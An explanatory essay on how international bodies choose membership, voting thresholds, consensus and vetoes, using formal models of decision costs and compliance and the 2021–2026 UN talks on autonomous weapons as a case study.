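# Voting rules and restricted negotiating groups in international technology governance

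## What a decision procedure settles in an international body

Since the nineteenth century, governments have set up international bodies to make common rules for technologies that cross borders, among them the telegraph, nuclear power, satellites and deep-sea mining. The founders of such a body must decide whether to let every state help write the rules, including states that will only use the technology or live with its effects, or only the few states that have it. They must also decide how many participants have to agree before a rule passes. Governments that want common rules for the most advanced artificial intelligence, which companies in the United States and China build, now face the same decisions.

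An international body's decision procedure consists of the rules on who may take part in a decision, how votes count and how much agreement is needed. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) survey the main systems and conclude that all are controversial and unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this more to the intellectual difficulty of designing a system that lets a group decide efficiently while protecting each member's legitimate interests than to the great powers.

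### The parts of a decision procedure

A decision procedure has five parts: membership, the distribution of votes, the threshold, the legal force of the result, and the default outcome. Negotiators can vary each separately.

Membership rules settle who has a seat. ITER, the project to build an experimental fusion reactor, has seven members (China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States), while the World Health Organization (WHO) includes nearly every state. A body can also have a smaller decision-making group within its membership. All members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) meet in its General Conference, but a Board of 35 makes many of the decisions, and 13 of its seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. These details come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*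 (2026), a rough research note that draws partly on conversations with language models. Members need not be sovereign states. *An alternative mode of international order* (2014) describes how the International Telegraph Union and the Universal Postal Union admitted vassal states and colonies. The board of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, has a seat for the vaccine industry.

Excluding states can make it harder for an international body to raise money. The African Development Bank at first admitted only African countries, which wanted to escape the influence of rich ones. *Voting in International Economic Organizations* (Zamora, 1980) reports that the bank then had trouble raising private capital and in 1973 set up a separate fund that rich countries could join.

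A decision procedure settles how much each member's vote counts and how much agreement a proposal needs. This second element, the threshold, depends on both the fraction required and what it is a fraction of. Two thirds of all members is harder to reach than two thirds of the votes cast, because counting all members gives absences and abstentions the same effect as votes against. Many bodies also set a higher threshold for more important subjects.

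A decision may bind the members or only advise them. UN General Assembly resolutions are mostly advisory. Forethought attributes this to the powerful states, which expected to lose votes there and made sure that losing would do them little harm. The UN Security Council, by contrast, can bind every UN member.

The default outcome is what applies if the body fails to decide. Usually the existing situation continues, which favors members who prefer it, but founders can choose a different default. In the World Trade Organization (WTO), a ruling in a trade dispute takes effect unless the members agree by consensus to reject it. The early rules of Intelsat, the satellite communications body founded in 1964, required major decisions to be unanimous or, failing that, to have the votes of the United States plus another 12.5% of the total, which required some European support. After 60 days of deadlock,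 the default was a lower threshold for some of those decisions. The extra share fell to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without any European vote.

### Majority, consensus, veto and related terms

- A majority is more than half of the votes. The UN General Assembly passes ordinary resolutions by majority.
- A supermajority is a required share above one half and below all. Members of the WHO need two thirds to appoint its Director-General.
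- Unanimity means that a proposal passes only when every member votes in favour. The 1960 convention of the European Free Trade Association required it for decisions of the association's council.
- Consensus means that a proposal passes without a vote when no participant formally objects. This is the normal practice of the WTO.
- Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes. In ITER the European Union holds about 45% of the votes and each of the other six members about 9%.
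- A veto is the power of one member to stop a decision alone. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each have one in the Security Council.

Most real procedures combine several of these. A Security Council resolution needs a supermajority of nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of the five permanent members. A supermajority rule can also create a veto when votes are weighted. Amendments at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) need 85% of the weighted votes, so any member with more than 15% can block them, and only the United States has that many.

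Consensus differs from unanimity in that a member can let a proposal pass by staying silent, although some researchers treat the two as one rule. Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, cites a General Assembly resolution on an IAEA report that received 146 votes in favour, none against and five abstentions. The resolution would have failed under unanimity, but it could have passed by consensus without a vote if the five abstainers had been willing to stay silent. The WTO's narrower definition allows only a member present at the meeting to prevent consensus, and only by formally objecting.

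Other bodies use "consensus" more loosely. Gould's conference draft *What Consensus?* (2016) collects examples. At the International Renewable Energy Agency, a decision can count as consensual even if two members object. The chair of the IMF's Executive Board looks for the "sense of the meeting", which means a position whose supporters hold enough weighted votes to win if anyone called a vote. Gould concludes that the only constant is the absence of voting, and that consensus has no fixed threshold. This seems right as a description of practice, so a reader can learn rather little from the word in a treaty until the rules of procedure define an objection and what happens after one.

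### Membership and threshold as separate choices

Both small and large groups may decide by consensus or by vote, though there is some tendency for small groups to use consensus and large ones to vote. In Gould's data, 15% of organisations with fewer than 30 members used unanimity, and none with more than 61 did.

| | Consensus | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Large body, open to most states | World Trade Organization | UN General Assembly |
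| Small body, limited membership | NATO, the North Atlantic military alliance | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |

These categories are simpler than the way the bodies actually decide. CERN's members look for consensus before they vote. The WTO's treaty permits votes, but in practice members do not hold them. The UN General Assembly adopts about three quarters of its resolutions without a vote.

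The distinction between who negotiates and how they decide matters for anyone who wants to change a slow body. Someone frustrated with consensus among 150 states could propose a smaller group, which would deny the excluded states a say, or majority voting, which would keep every state in the negotiations but remove its power to block a decision alone. A proposal to leave governance of a technology to the five or ten states that possess it is incomplete until it specifies how those states will decide.

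### Two meanings of participation

Participation can mean having a say in making a rule or being bound by it, and a state can do either without the other. Every UN member must obey the Security Council's binding resolutions, though only fifteen states vote on them. At the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which met in the 1970s to agree rules for the oceans, the industrial states had a full say but could still decline to be bound. Developing countries had enough votes to win any decision there, but Lockwood Payton recounts that they accepted a search for consensus before any vote on substance, because a seabed treaty without the states able to mine the seabed would have achieved little.

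States that expect to have little say in an organisation's decisions often secure a right to leave it. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found withdrawal clauses in the founding treaties of 37 of 48 organisations with weighted voting (77%), 70 of 122 with majority voting (57%), and 39 of 94 that decide by unanimity (41%). The pattern fits their argument that the right to leave substitutes for a veto, but does not prove it, because founders choose both rules at the same time and for reasons that are hard to measure.

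### What it means for a rule to be effective

For a rule to succeed, the body has to adopt it, states have to comply with it, and their behaviour has to change in the way the drafters intended. Adoption is the easiest of these to measure. Sommerer and Tallberg, in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, measure it for 20 organisations between 1980 and 2015 as the number of policies each main interstate body produced per year. A body can have a high count even if its members comply with none of the policies.

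Compliance depends partly on monitoring and enforcement, which *The International Authority Database* treats as necessary for turning adopted decisions into action. It may also depend on how members reached the decision. Zamora argues that states are unlikely to observe even generally accepted rules if they think a body applies them arbitrarily and without proper voting safeguards. Grigorescu, in *Democratic Intergovernmental Organizations?*, likewise holds that those who must implement a decision are less likely to accept it if they think it was made unfairly. The voting threshold can therefore affect compliance as well as speed. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* models a setting in which nobody can force a sovereign state to comply, and finds that unanimity is the best rule in a wide range of cases.

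A treaty can also achieve full compliance without making ships any safer, for example by obliging shipowners to carry equipment that every ship already carries. Such a rule lacks depth, which is how far a rule requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Full compliance with a shallow rule may well change less than partial compliance with a deep one, so comparing decision procedures only by their compliance rates can mislead.

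### How the rules developed

The earliest international organisations required unanimous decisions because lawyers and diplomats thought that outvoting a state would violate its sovereignty. As late as the drafting of the Covenant of the League of Nations after the First World War, the British delegate Lord Robert Cecil declared that "all international decisions must by the nature ...".

Technical unions such as the International Telegraph Union, founded in 1865, and the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, began to decide matters by majority instead of unanimity. Forethought, following Zamora, gives three reasons: unanimity was impractical, the subject matter was narrow enough for states to risk losing a vote, and the delegates tended to be technical experts, who minded defeat less than diplomats did. The League of Nations formally kept unanimity for important questions, but its members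 increasingly used procedures that allowed majority decisions.

Weighted voting began before the end of the Second World War, the starting point many accounts give. Zamora traces it to the commission established in 1804 to govern navigation on the Rhine, which used weighted votes to choose its chief inspector. The International Institute of Agriculture later let each member choits own level of contribution, which determined its number of votes. When governments designed the IMF and the World Bank in 1944, they instead used a formula to estimate each country's economic strength and assign its votes accordingly. Every member also received 250 votes regardless of size, a compromise that Grigorescu thinks power and efficiency cannot fully explain without the influence of democratic norms.

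Some international bodies did not adopt weighted voting. Britain wanted it for the planned International Trade Organization, arguing that countries with little trade could otherwise outvote those responsible for most of it. The disagreement contributed to the organisation's failure, and the trade agreement that survived, the forerunner of the WTO, gave each state one vote. As colonies became independent, the new states pressed for equal votes elsewhere too. In 1976, after failing to obtain them in the International Fund for Agricultural Development, developing countries announced that they would keep fighting for them in every forum.

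The most recent shift is towards consensus. In Gould's dataset, 27% of organisations founded between 1945 and 1989 use consensus as their main rule, compared with 60% of those founded between 1990 and 2012. Gould's figures show its use fluctuating until about 1980 and climbing steeply and steadily only after 1990, whereas legal scholars had dated the rise to the 1960s and linked it to decolonisation.

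### How common each rule is

The standard count comes from *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015), which coded the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 45% chose majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. Daßler and colleagues reused this coding, with small changes to the sample and an extension to 2014, and found similar shares. Of their 264 organisations, 122 (46%) had majority voting, 94 (36%) unanimity and 48 (18%) weighted voting.

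Blake and Payton record only one rule per organisation, the one its highest body was supposed to use for ordinary business when the organisation was founded. The WTO therefore appears under majority voting, although its members decide by consensus. Blake and Payton also count supermajority rules as majority voting and code consensus as unanimity, and Gould criticises the latter choice. Gould separates consensus from unanimity in a different sample of 219 organisations and finds that over 40% use consensus and that unanimity is the rarest rule. The 35% is best read as the share of organisations whose written rules let any single member block a decision.

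Banks and commodity organisations account for much of the figure for weighted voting, so it is weak evidence of how often states have accepted unequal votes in bodies that regulate a technology.

### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year. At the end of 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models. Chinese developers are some months behind and make the best open-weight models, meaning models whose numerical parameters anyone can download. The leading developers are therefore companies, whereas the IAEA, which is often used as a template for proposed AI bodies, was designed to deal with states.

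## How the number of votes required trades speed against protection

Requiring more votes protects members from decisions they oppose, but it also makes every decision slower and less likely to pass, even those that nearly all members want. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock modeled this trade-off in "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They wrote about citizens choosing a constitution, and Posner and Sykes later applied similar reasoning to states.

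### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

Suppose a body has n members and a proposal needs k votes to pass. A member must choose k before it knows which proposals will come up. It expects to bear a decision cost, D(k), which is the time and effort of getting k members to agree. It also expects some harm from decisions the others make against its interests. Buchanan and Tullock call this the external cost, E(k).

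E(k) is highest when k is 1, because any one member can then commit all the others. Buchanan and Tullock's example is a town that repairs a street whenever one resident asks and bills every taxpayer. Each resident weighs the full benefit of a better street against a small share of the bill, so the town spends too much on roads. As k rises, fewer decisions go against any given member. At unanimity E(k) is zero, because no member will agree to a decision that harms it.

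D(k) rises with k, and rises fastest near unanimity. If a proposal needs six votes out of ten, a member that demands too much for its vote gets nothing, because the others can seek another member's vote instead. If the proposal needs all ten votes, each member can hold out for most of the gains from the agreement. Buchanan and Tullock expected the rewards to go to the most stubborn and unreasonable bargainers. They also counted the value of agreements never reached as a decision cost, and thought the total might approach infinity in a sizable group that required unanimity.

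The best threshold is the k at which E(k) + D(k) is lowest. For example, suppose that in a body of ten, E(k) = (10 − k)² and D(k) = k²/2, in arbitrary units. The sum is 81.5 if one vote is enough, 34 at six votes, 33.5 at seven and 50 at ten, so seven is best. If losing a vote becomes twice as harmful, E(k) doubles and the best threshold rises to eight.

This reasoning gives no special status to the simple majority. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a rational person would always want unanimity if decision costs were close to zero. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, the chapter after that, presents these costs as the only rational economic justification for requiring less than unanimity.

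The best threshold need not lie in the middle either. Where a decision could take away someone's property, Buchanan and Tullock expected E(k) to stay high until k is close to n. A person might then prefer no collective decisions at all to any rule much weaker than unanimity. A state considering whether to give an international body power over its weapons or a major industry is probably in a similar position. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (Nguyen, 2024) shows more generally that if both cost curves bulge upwards, the total cost is lowest at one of the two ends, either unanimity or no collective action. Decision costs could have that shape if each member that agrees makes the next one easier to persuade. Several thresholds can also tie for the lowest total cost, in which case the members need some other way to choose among them.

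### Differing stakes, patience and exit

According to Forethought's summary, Posner and Sykes explain the voting rules of international organisations by four factors: decision costs, the costs of exploitation by other members, differences in what states stand to gain or lose, and states' discount factors. The first two correspond to D(k) and E(k). A discount factor measures patience on a scale from 0 to 1. A state with a discount factor of 0.9 values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit now.

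An ordinary vote records which side a state is on, but not how much it has at stake. Suppose six states would each gain 1 from a rule and four would each lose 3. The rule passes by six votes to four, although together the ten states lose 6. Unanimity would block this rule, but it would also block one from which nine states each gained 3 and the tenth lost 1. Posner and Sykes's theoretical answer is quadratic voting, in which members can buy extra votes on an issue at a steeply rising price. One vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so a state with a vital interest can outweigh several states that hardly care. Posner and Sykes concede that the idea may be too new or unusual to be adopted soon.

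A patient state, which expects to take part in many future decisions, can tolerate losing some of them. Posner and Sykes therefore predict lower voting thresholds in groups of patient states, and also in groups whose members resemble one another. Since they expect richer states to be more patient, they predict lower thresholds in organisations of rich states than in poor or mixed ones. CERN fits this prediction because its members are mostly rich and its rules allow majority votes. NATO's members are also mostly rich, but it requires consensus, perhaps because a wrong decision about war would harm a member far more than one about particle physics.

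A right to leave, which Daßler and colleagues see as a substitute for a veto, limits what a member can lose by being outvoted. It gives less protection to a state that depends on the organisation for money or technology. A state that can do without the organisation has more leverage, especially if the organisation needs that state. Its threat to leave may work almost like a veto, even where the formal rule is a simple majority.

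### How the chance of agreement changes

Suppose each state favours a given proposal with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all n states favour it is 0.8ⁿ. A proposal that needs unanimity therefore passes 64% of the time with two members, 33% with five and 11% with ten. With 35 members, the size of the IAEA's Board, it passes 0.04% of the time, or about once in 2,500 proposals. A proposal that needs only a simple majority of the same 35 passes over 99.9% of the time.

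The thresholds in between give the following results, if all 35 members vote.

| Votes required out of 35 | Chance that the proposal passes | Members needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (simple majority) | over 99.9% | 18 |
| 24 (two thirds) | 97% | 12 |
| 27 (three quarters) | 75% | 9 |
| 28 (four fifths) | 60% | 8 |
| 32 (nine tenths) | 6% | 4 |
| 34 (all but one) | 0.4% | 2 |
| 35 (unanimity) | 0.04% | 1 |

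Almost all of the fall in a proposal's chance of passing happens between 24 and 32 votes. *The Value of Formalism* (Dougherty, Edward and Ragan, 2013) describes the same pattern, in which proposals almost always pass under low thresholds and almost always fail under high ones, with a steep decline between. Here, moving from unanimity to two thirds would gain nearly all the speed that a simple majority would. But this depends on how popular proposals are. If each of 35 states has a 0.6 probability of supporting a proposal, it passes 89% of the time under a simple majority and only about 20% under a two-thirds rule.

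The steep decline also affects E(k). Dougherty and colleagues simulated 100 voters in three groups: one that tended to gain from a proposal, one that tended to lose and one that tended to be neutral. The typical voter's expected loss was slightly above 0.1 on their scale for thresholds below 45 votes. It fell sharply between 45 and 55 and stayed close to zero up to unanimity. On that evidence, a threshold of 60 protects people about as well as unanimity. However, opinion in the simulation was evenly divided, so thresholds above 60 protected voters mainly because hardly anything could pass. A more popular proposal could reach 60 votes and still harm the minority.

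A threshold set as a fraction can become harder to reach as a body grows. Dixon and Holden (2009) argue this about the rules for amending the US Constitution in *Amending the Constitution*. If each member independently supports a proposal with probability 0.6 and two thirds must agree, the proposal passes 65% of the time with 3 members, 29% with 30 and about 6% with 150. This is because support in a larger group is less likely to rise far above the 60% average by chance. The effect reverses when average support is above the threshold, so the same proposal is more likely to win a simple majority vote in a large body than in a small one.

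### Correlated interests, amendments and bargains

States do not decide independently. If the 35 states form five blocs of seven, each voting as one, unanimity succeeds 33% of the time, the same rate as for five independent states. The success rate of a simple majority falls to 94%. Alliances and shared interests can therefore make unanimity in a large body much more likely than the 0.04% calculated for independent votes.

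Correlation can also have the opposite effect. Suppose 28 of the states support every proposal and the other seven oppose every one. Average support is still 80%, but no proposal passes under unanimity, while every proposal passes under a two-thirds rule and the same seven states always lose. In Buchanan and Tullock's model, a member chooses a threshold without knowing which side it will be on. But a state that expects to be among the seven has no reason to accept two thirds, however efficient it would be for the group.

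Negotiators can also rewrite a proposal that would fail. If amendments raise each state's probability of support from 0.8 to 0.95, unanimity among 35 independent states succeeds 17% of the time, and at 0.99 it succeeds 70% of the time. The resulting agreement may be shallower, since the easiest way to satisfy a reluctant state is often to ask less of it. Still, any comparison that holds the proposal fixed is biased against unanimity, because a drafter who needs every vote has a reason to write something that every member can accept. Earlier research concluded that unanimity was uniquely bad because it destroyed information that the voters held, but *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (Bond and Eraslan, 2007) shows that this conclusion depends on assuming that the voting rule does not affect what is proposed.

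Dougherty and colleagues find that a high threshold can be best if extra rounds of negotiation make each draft much better than the last, and a lower one if each draft is only slightly better. They also find an exception to the rule that E(k) falls as k rises. If successive drafts increasingly favour some groups at the expense of others, a low threshold may pass an early and fairly harmless version, while a middling one may delay agreement until a later version that does the losers more harm. Under a very high threshold, a few members that misjudge their own interests can block a proposal that would benefit everyone.

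Members can sometimes pay for a vote. If four states each gain 3 from a rule and a fifth loses 4, the four could compensate the fifth and still be better off. The fifth state would accept anything above 4, but the others could afford almost 12, so it has a reason to hold out for more. A state that secretly likes the rule may also pretend to oppose it to be paid. Payments let some good proposals pass under unanimity, but they also make holding out more profitable.

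Issue linkage, which means settling several matters in one package, can also compensate states that lose from a rule without paying them. One state might gain 5 from a safety rule and lose 2 from a rule on sharing equipment, while another loses 2 from the first and gains 5 from the second. Each would veto the rule that hurts it, but both gain 3 from the package. However, a member can then hold up the whole package over a single item.

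### Blocking and the default outcome

If a proposal needs k of n votes, any n − k + 1 members can block it, because only k − 1 others remain. In a body of 35, the smallest blocking group has 12 members under a two-thirds rule and one under unanimity. Each extra vote required reduces that group by one member.

Thresholds of half or less create a different problem, because two opposing groups can each have enough votes to reverse the other's decisions. Dougherty and colleagues take this point from the economist Dennis Mueller. If 40 votes out of 100 are enough, 43 members can adopt a tax for street repairs and 45 others can then repeal it. The problem disappears if the low threshold applies to making a decision but not to reversing it. For example, four of the nine justices of the US Supreme Court can decide to hear a case, and the other five cannot reverse that decision.

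Blocking a proposal leaves the default outcome in place. Suppose ten states must decide whether companies may use a new technology, and each state independently favours permission with probability 0.8. If the technology is banned until the states unanimously permit it, they permit it 11% of the time. If it is allowed until they unanimously ban it, a ban passes about once in ten million cases. The default matters much less under a simple majority. The technology is then permitted 97% of the time if the default is a ban and over 99% of the time if the default is permission.

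Unanimity therefore favours caution about a technology only if the technology is prohibited by default. Many international rules restrict something that states or companies could otherwise do, and a veto over such a rule protects those who want to carry on. A state downwind of its neighbour's nuclear reactor gains nothing from a veto over reactor safety standards if the default is to have no standards. Buchanan and Tullock allowed for this kind of harm, which they treated as a result of leaving an activity to private choice, but a high voting threshold does nothing to reduce it.

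Founders can also shift blocking power from members who want to keep a rule to members who want to end it by making the rule expire. If ten states adopt a five-year ban that lapses unless all of them renew it, any one of them can end the ban after five years. If the ban instead lasts until all ten agree to lift it, any one of them can keep it in force indefinitely. A member that is content with what happens if no agreement is reached loses nothing by waiting, so it can demand more concessions in return for its vote.

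### When an outvoted state complies

So far the assumption has been that states obey a decision once it has passed. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, the economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli examine what happens when nobody can force states to comply. The paper circulated in 2003, and a version appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2006.

In the model, N members face a long series of yes-or-no decisions about joint action, such as adopting a common standard. Each action brings every member a benefit B, but only if all of them take part. For each member, the cost of an action is either low (L, less than B) or high (H, more than B). Members do not know in advance which actions will be costly for them. When an issue comes up, each member learns its own cost, votes, and then decides whether to act.

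If an outside authority could enforce the result, the best rule would be to act whenever the members' total gains exceed their total losses. That happens when the number in favour is at least N(H − B)/(H − L), rounded up. For example, with three members, B = 1, L = 0.5 and H = 1.5, a supporter gains 0.5 from the action and an opponent loses 0.5. The formula gives 1.5, so the best threshold is two votes out of three.

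Without an enforcer, unanimity still works. The members act only when all of them gain, so none has a reason to back out. A majority rule is different because an outvoted member can save H − B, here 0.5, by refusing to act. What restrains it is the threat that the others will stop cooperating. If the discount factor is δ and the average member gains U from each decision under the rule, future cooperation is worth δU/(1 − δ). The outvoted member complies only if

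H − B ≤ δU/(1 − δ).

In the example, suppose each member is equally likely to be for or against an action, independently of the others. All three favour it one time in eight, and each then gains 0.5. Exactly two favour it three times in eight, and the average gain is then one sixth. U is therefore 0.125 under majority rule, twice the 0.0625 under unanimity. But the condition holds only if δ is at least 0.8. If the members are less patient, they do better with unanimity, because an outvoted member would ignore a majority decision.

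δ reflects patience, but it is also higher when governments are stable and when the organisation makes decisions often, because the next decision then comes sooner. On this account, a technical body that makes frequent decisions can sustain majority voting more easily than one that meets every few years to settle a single large question.

Setting the threshold between the best majority and unanimity does not improve compliance. Raising it from 60% to 75%, for example, leaves an outvoted member with just as much to gain from refusing to comply, and it makes membership less valuable because fewer worthwhile decisions pass. This conclusion probably depends partly on the simplifying assumption that all opponents lose the same amount, but it suggests that requiring a supermajority does not solve the problem of noncompliance.

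Maggi and Morelli find that unanimity suits members less well when their interests are similar, even though they would often agree anyway. If the number of members in favour in the three-member example is equally likely to be zero, one, two or three, members agree more often than before. Majority rule then yields about 0.167 per decision and unanimity 0.125. The advantage of majority rule has shrunk, but membership is worth more, so an outvoted member has more to lose. Majority rule can therefore sustain itself at a δ of 0.75 instead of 0.8.

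In Maggi and Morelli's model, high stakes make majority rule harder to sustain, because an outvoted member gains more by refusing to comply. When members are moderately patient, the model favours unanimity for sensitive issues and majority voting for technical ones. The European Union roughly follows this division, requiring unanimity for matters such as foreign policy and the admission of new members. Buchanan and Tullock also favour high thresholds for grave decisions, but because members fear the harm of being outvoted.

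Payments to the losing side make majority rule easier to sustain, but the winners may refuse to pay once the action has been taken, and a member that favours the action may vote against it in the hope of compensation. If δ is low enough, unanimity is still the best rule. When Maggi and Morelli let the organisation admit new members over time, they find that it may move from unanimity to majority rule but never back.

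### Unequal states and hidden violations

The punishment in Maggi and Morelli's analysis is a permanent end to cooperation. They admit this threat is not very credible, since all the members would soon want to cooperate again. They suggest expelling the offender instead, which would deter it just as much and let the others continue cooperating with only a modest loss. But expulsion is a weak threat against a state whose participation the others need, such as the main producer of the technology.

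The model also treats states as equals that cannot foresee which issues will hurt them. Maggi and Morelli recognise that some states have less to lose if the organisation breaks up, so are harder to punish. They have not fully worked out this case, but expect that when states are moderately patient, the best rule would give only the more powerful members a veto. Caro-Burnett, in *Optimal voting rules for international organizations*, extends the model to unequal states and finds that, over a large range of discount factors, the best rule gives voting power to only some of them. This offers a reason for unequal voting rights that does not depend on strong states being able to impose them, though it takes the inequality between states as given.

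Two further assumptions matter for rules about technology. The basic model assumes that a refusal to act is obvious, because the joint action fails without every member. But a state that secretly breaks a limit on weapons or exports may go unnoticed for years, which weakens the threat of losing future cooperation. Maggi and Morelli also consider actions that can succeed without everyone. When patience is low, the best rule for such actions lets the willing members go ahead without the rest, if there are enough of them. However, this assumes that those who stay out benefit little or not at all, as Maggi and Morelli think was true of Britain when it did not adopt the euro. If a safety rule protects every country, including those that ignore it, even a state that voted for the rule may be tempted to leave compliance to others.

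## Consensus and the power to block

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. If 35 states decided independently, they would rarely all agree, but the CCW's parties do reach some decisions because negotiators rewrite a text until the last objectors give way, and because staying silent commits a government to less than voting in favour. The parties have spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, and their 2026 meetings illustrate how the consensus procedure works.

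### How a meeting reaches consensus

In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of government experts to formulate "by consensus" the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, without prejudging the nature of that instrument (decision reproduced in United Nations, 2025). The parties could therefore start work before agreeing whether the instrument would be binding.

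The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals into a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it for more than two years. He described the process to a preparatory committee in September 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, and he also held numerous informal consultations. Informal talks let delegates explore a compromise without committing their governments, and let the chair find out which passages will draw an objection before anyone has to object in public.

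The *Rolling text*, a December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS, 2025), rested on the understanding that no part of it had reached consensus until all of it had. This lets a delegation accept one paragraph provisionally while it waits to see what happens to another, or reopen on the last day a paragraph that everyone else thought was finished.

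Even when the chair expects no objection, he or she asks whether there is one before declaring a decision. In a United Nations transcript of the preparatory committee's opening, the chair asks, "May I take it that the Preparatory Committee wishes to proceed accordingly?" and, when nobody objects, says, "It is so decided." Some organisations do the same in writing. In the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the chair can set a deadline for a draft decision, which passes unless a member objects or proposes an amendment in time. Either way, a government that objects does so by name and often alone, which discourages objections on minor points.

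A formal objection stops the decision, but the chair will usually suspend the meeting and return to informal talks before accepting failure. In the last hours of the expert group's final session, according to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch put the disputed description of an autonomous weapon on a screen. He read out the understandings behind it, including that the description depended on what a system could do, not what it was designed for. He proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a session run past its scheduled end, and called the delegates back for 7.30 that evening. The group adopted its report on 4 September.

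A state that still has doubts can let a text pass and put its own reading on record. Turkey did this before the adoption. It said that the elements created no new legal obligations, that "must" referred only to obligations each state already had, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Although the report was not binding, Turkey's statement served a purpose similar to that of a treaty reservation, a formal statement that excludes or changes a provision for the state that makes it.

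A few days later, Austria asked for negotiations on a binding protocol based on the same elements. Two governments with opposite aims had joined the same consensus, so the absence of objections is weaker evidence of agreement than the same number of votes in favour would be.

### Equal vetoes and unequal power

Under consensus, the smallest member can stop a decision as easily as the largest. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), by the legal scholar Richard Steinberg, examines why trade negotiations under this rule nevertheless produced results that favoured the United States and the European Community. Steinberg attributes this to their large markets, which gave them something to withhold, and to their control of the drafting. They settled proposals between themselves and then with a slightly wider circle, in what became known as "green room" meetings. By the time the other members saw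 a text, they could change little of it.

Steinberg's main example is the end of the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that created the WTO. Many developing countries disliked parts of the package, especially its rules on intellectual property. The United States and the European Community withdrew from the old trade agreement and joined the new organisation, which other countries could enter only by accepting the whole package. A country that refused would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. The developing countries were never outvoted and all formally consented.

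Steinberg argues that powerful states keep the consensus rule, even though they have to work around it, because it makes weaker states reveal what they can and cannot accept. It also makes the result look legitimate. He describes the formal equality of members as "organized hypocrisy".

Weaker states do use their vetoes, and sometimes win. Since 1998 WTO members had repeatedly renewed a moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software and films sent online. At the WTO's conference in Yaoundé in March 2026, the United States wanted a long or permanent extension, with support from the European Union and Japan. Brazil blocked a compromise, linking the matter to unresolved talks on agriculture, according to The New Indian Express' *WTO meeting ends without consensus on issues like e-commerce moratorium, IFD*. The moratorium expired for the first time on 30 March, according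 to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

Brazil's position was strong because the moratorium would lapse unless everyone renewed it. Brazil is also a large economy, and a small country that depends on a great power for aid or trade would find it harder to hold out. The reply to Steinberg therefore applies better to fairly strong developing countries that want to block a rule than to states that need others to adopt a new one.

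### Autonomous weapons

Steinberg wrote about powerful states that wanted agreements, whereas the military powers in the talks on autonomous weapons have mostly wanted to avoid an agreement, and consensus makes that easier.

At the CCW's review conference in 2021, a majority of countries wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The conference settled for ten days of further talks in 2022, the number Russia demanded. The campaigner Ray Acheson reports in *Blatant Abuse Of Consensus By Russia* that everyone else in that discussion wanted more days, including the United States, which asked for two extra.

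Spain objected that if every delegation but one could agree, consensus should mean following the others. Sixteen states, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, said that governments should invoke consensus "responsibly and seldom". But they had no way to enforce this under the rules, and Russia did not have to persuade anyone that its objections were reasonable.

Acheson also noticed that other delegations who disliked the proposals stayed quiet, perhaps because Russia was objecting for them. Under consensus, once one state has blocked a text, no other state has to reveal its position, so observers can mistake shared reluctance for obstruction by a single country.

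The expert group's September 2026 report was an advance on 2021. It contained an agreed description of autonomous weapons, which the American delegate said had long eluded the group, and passages on human judgment and control. But Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human control in practice. A *Washington Post* investigation, summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), reported that the United States and Russia had forced out several safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Still, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the remaining text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

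In October the same subject came before the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and decides by vote. There, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

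The CCW's next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. On the first day, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part in the debate. The objection halted the formal proceedings because even the agenda needed consensus. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, then moved the discussion into closed consultations. Russia's power to block procedure therefore also affected who could follow the negotiations and speak in them.

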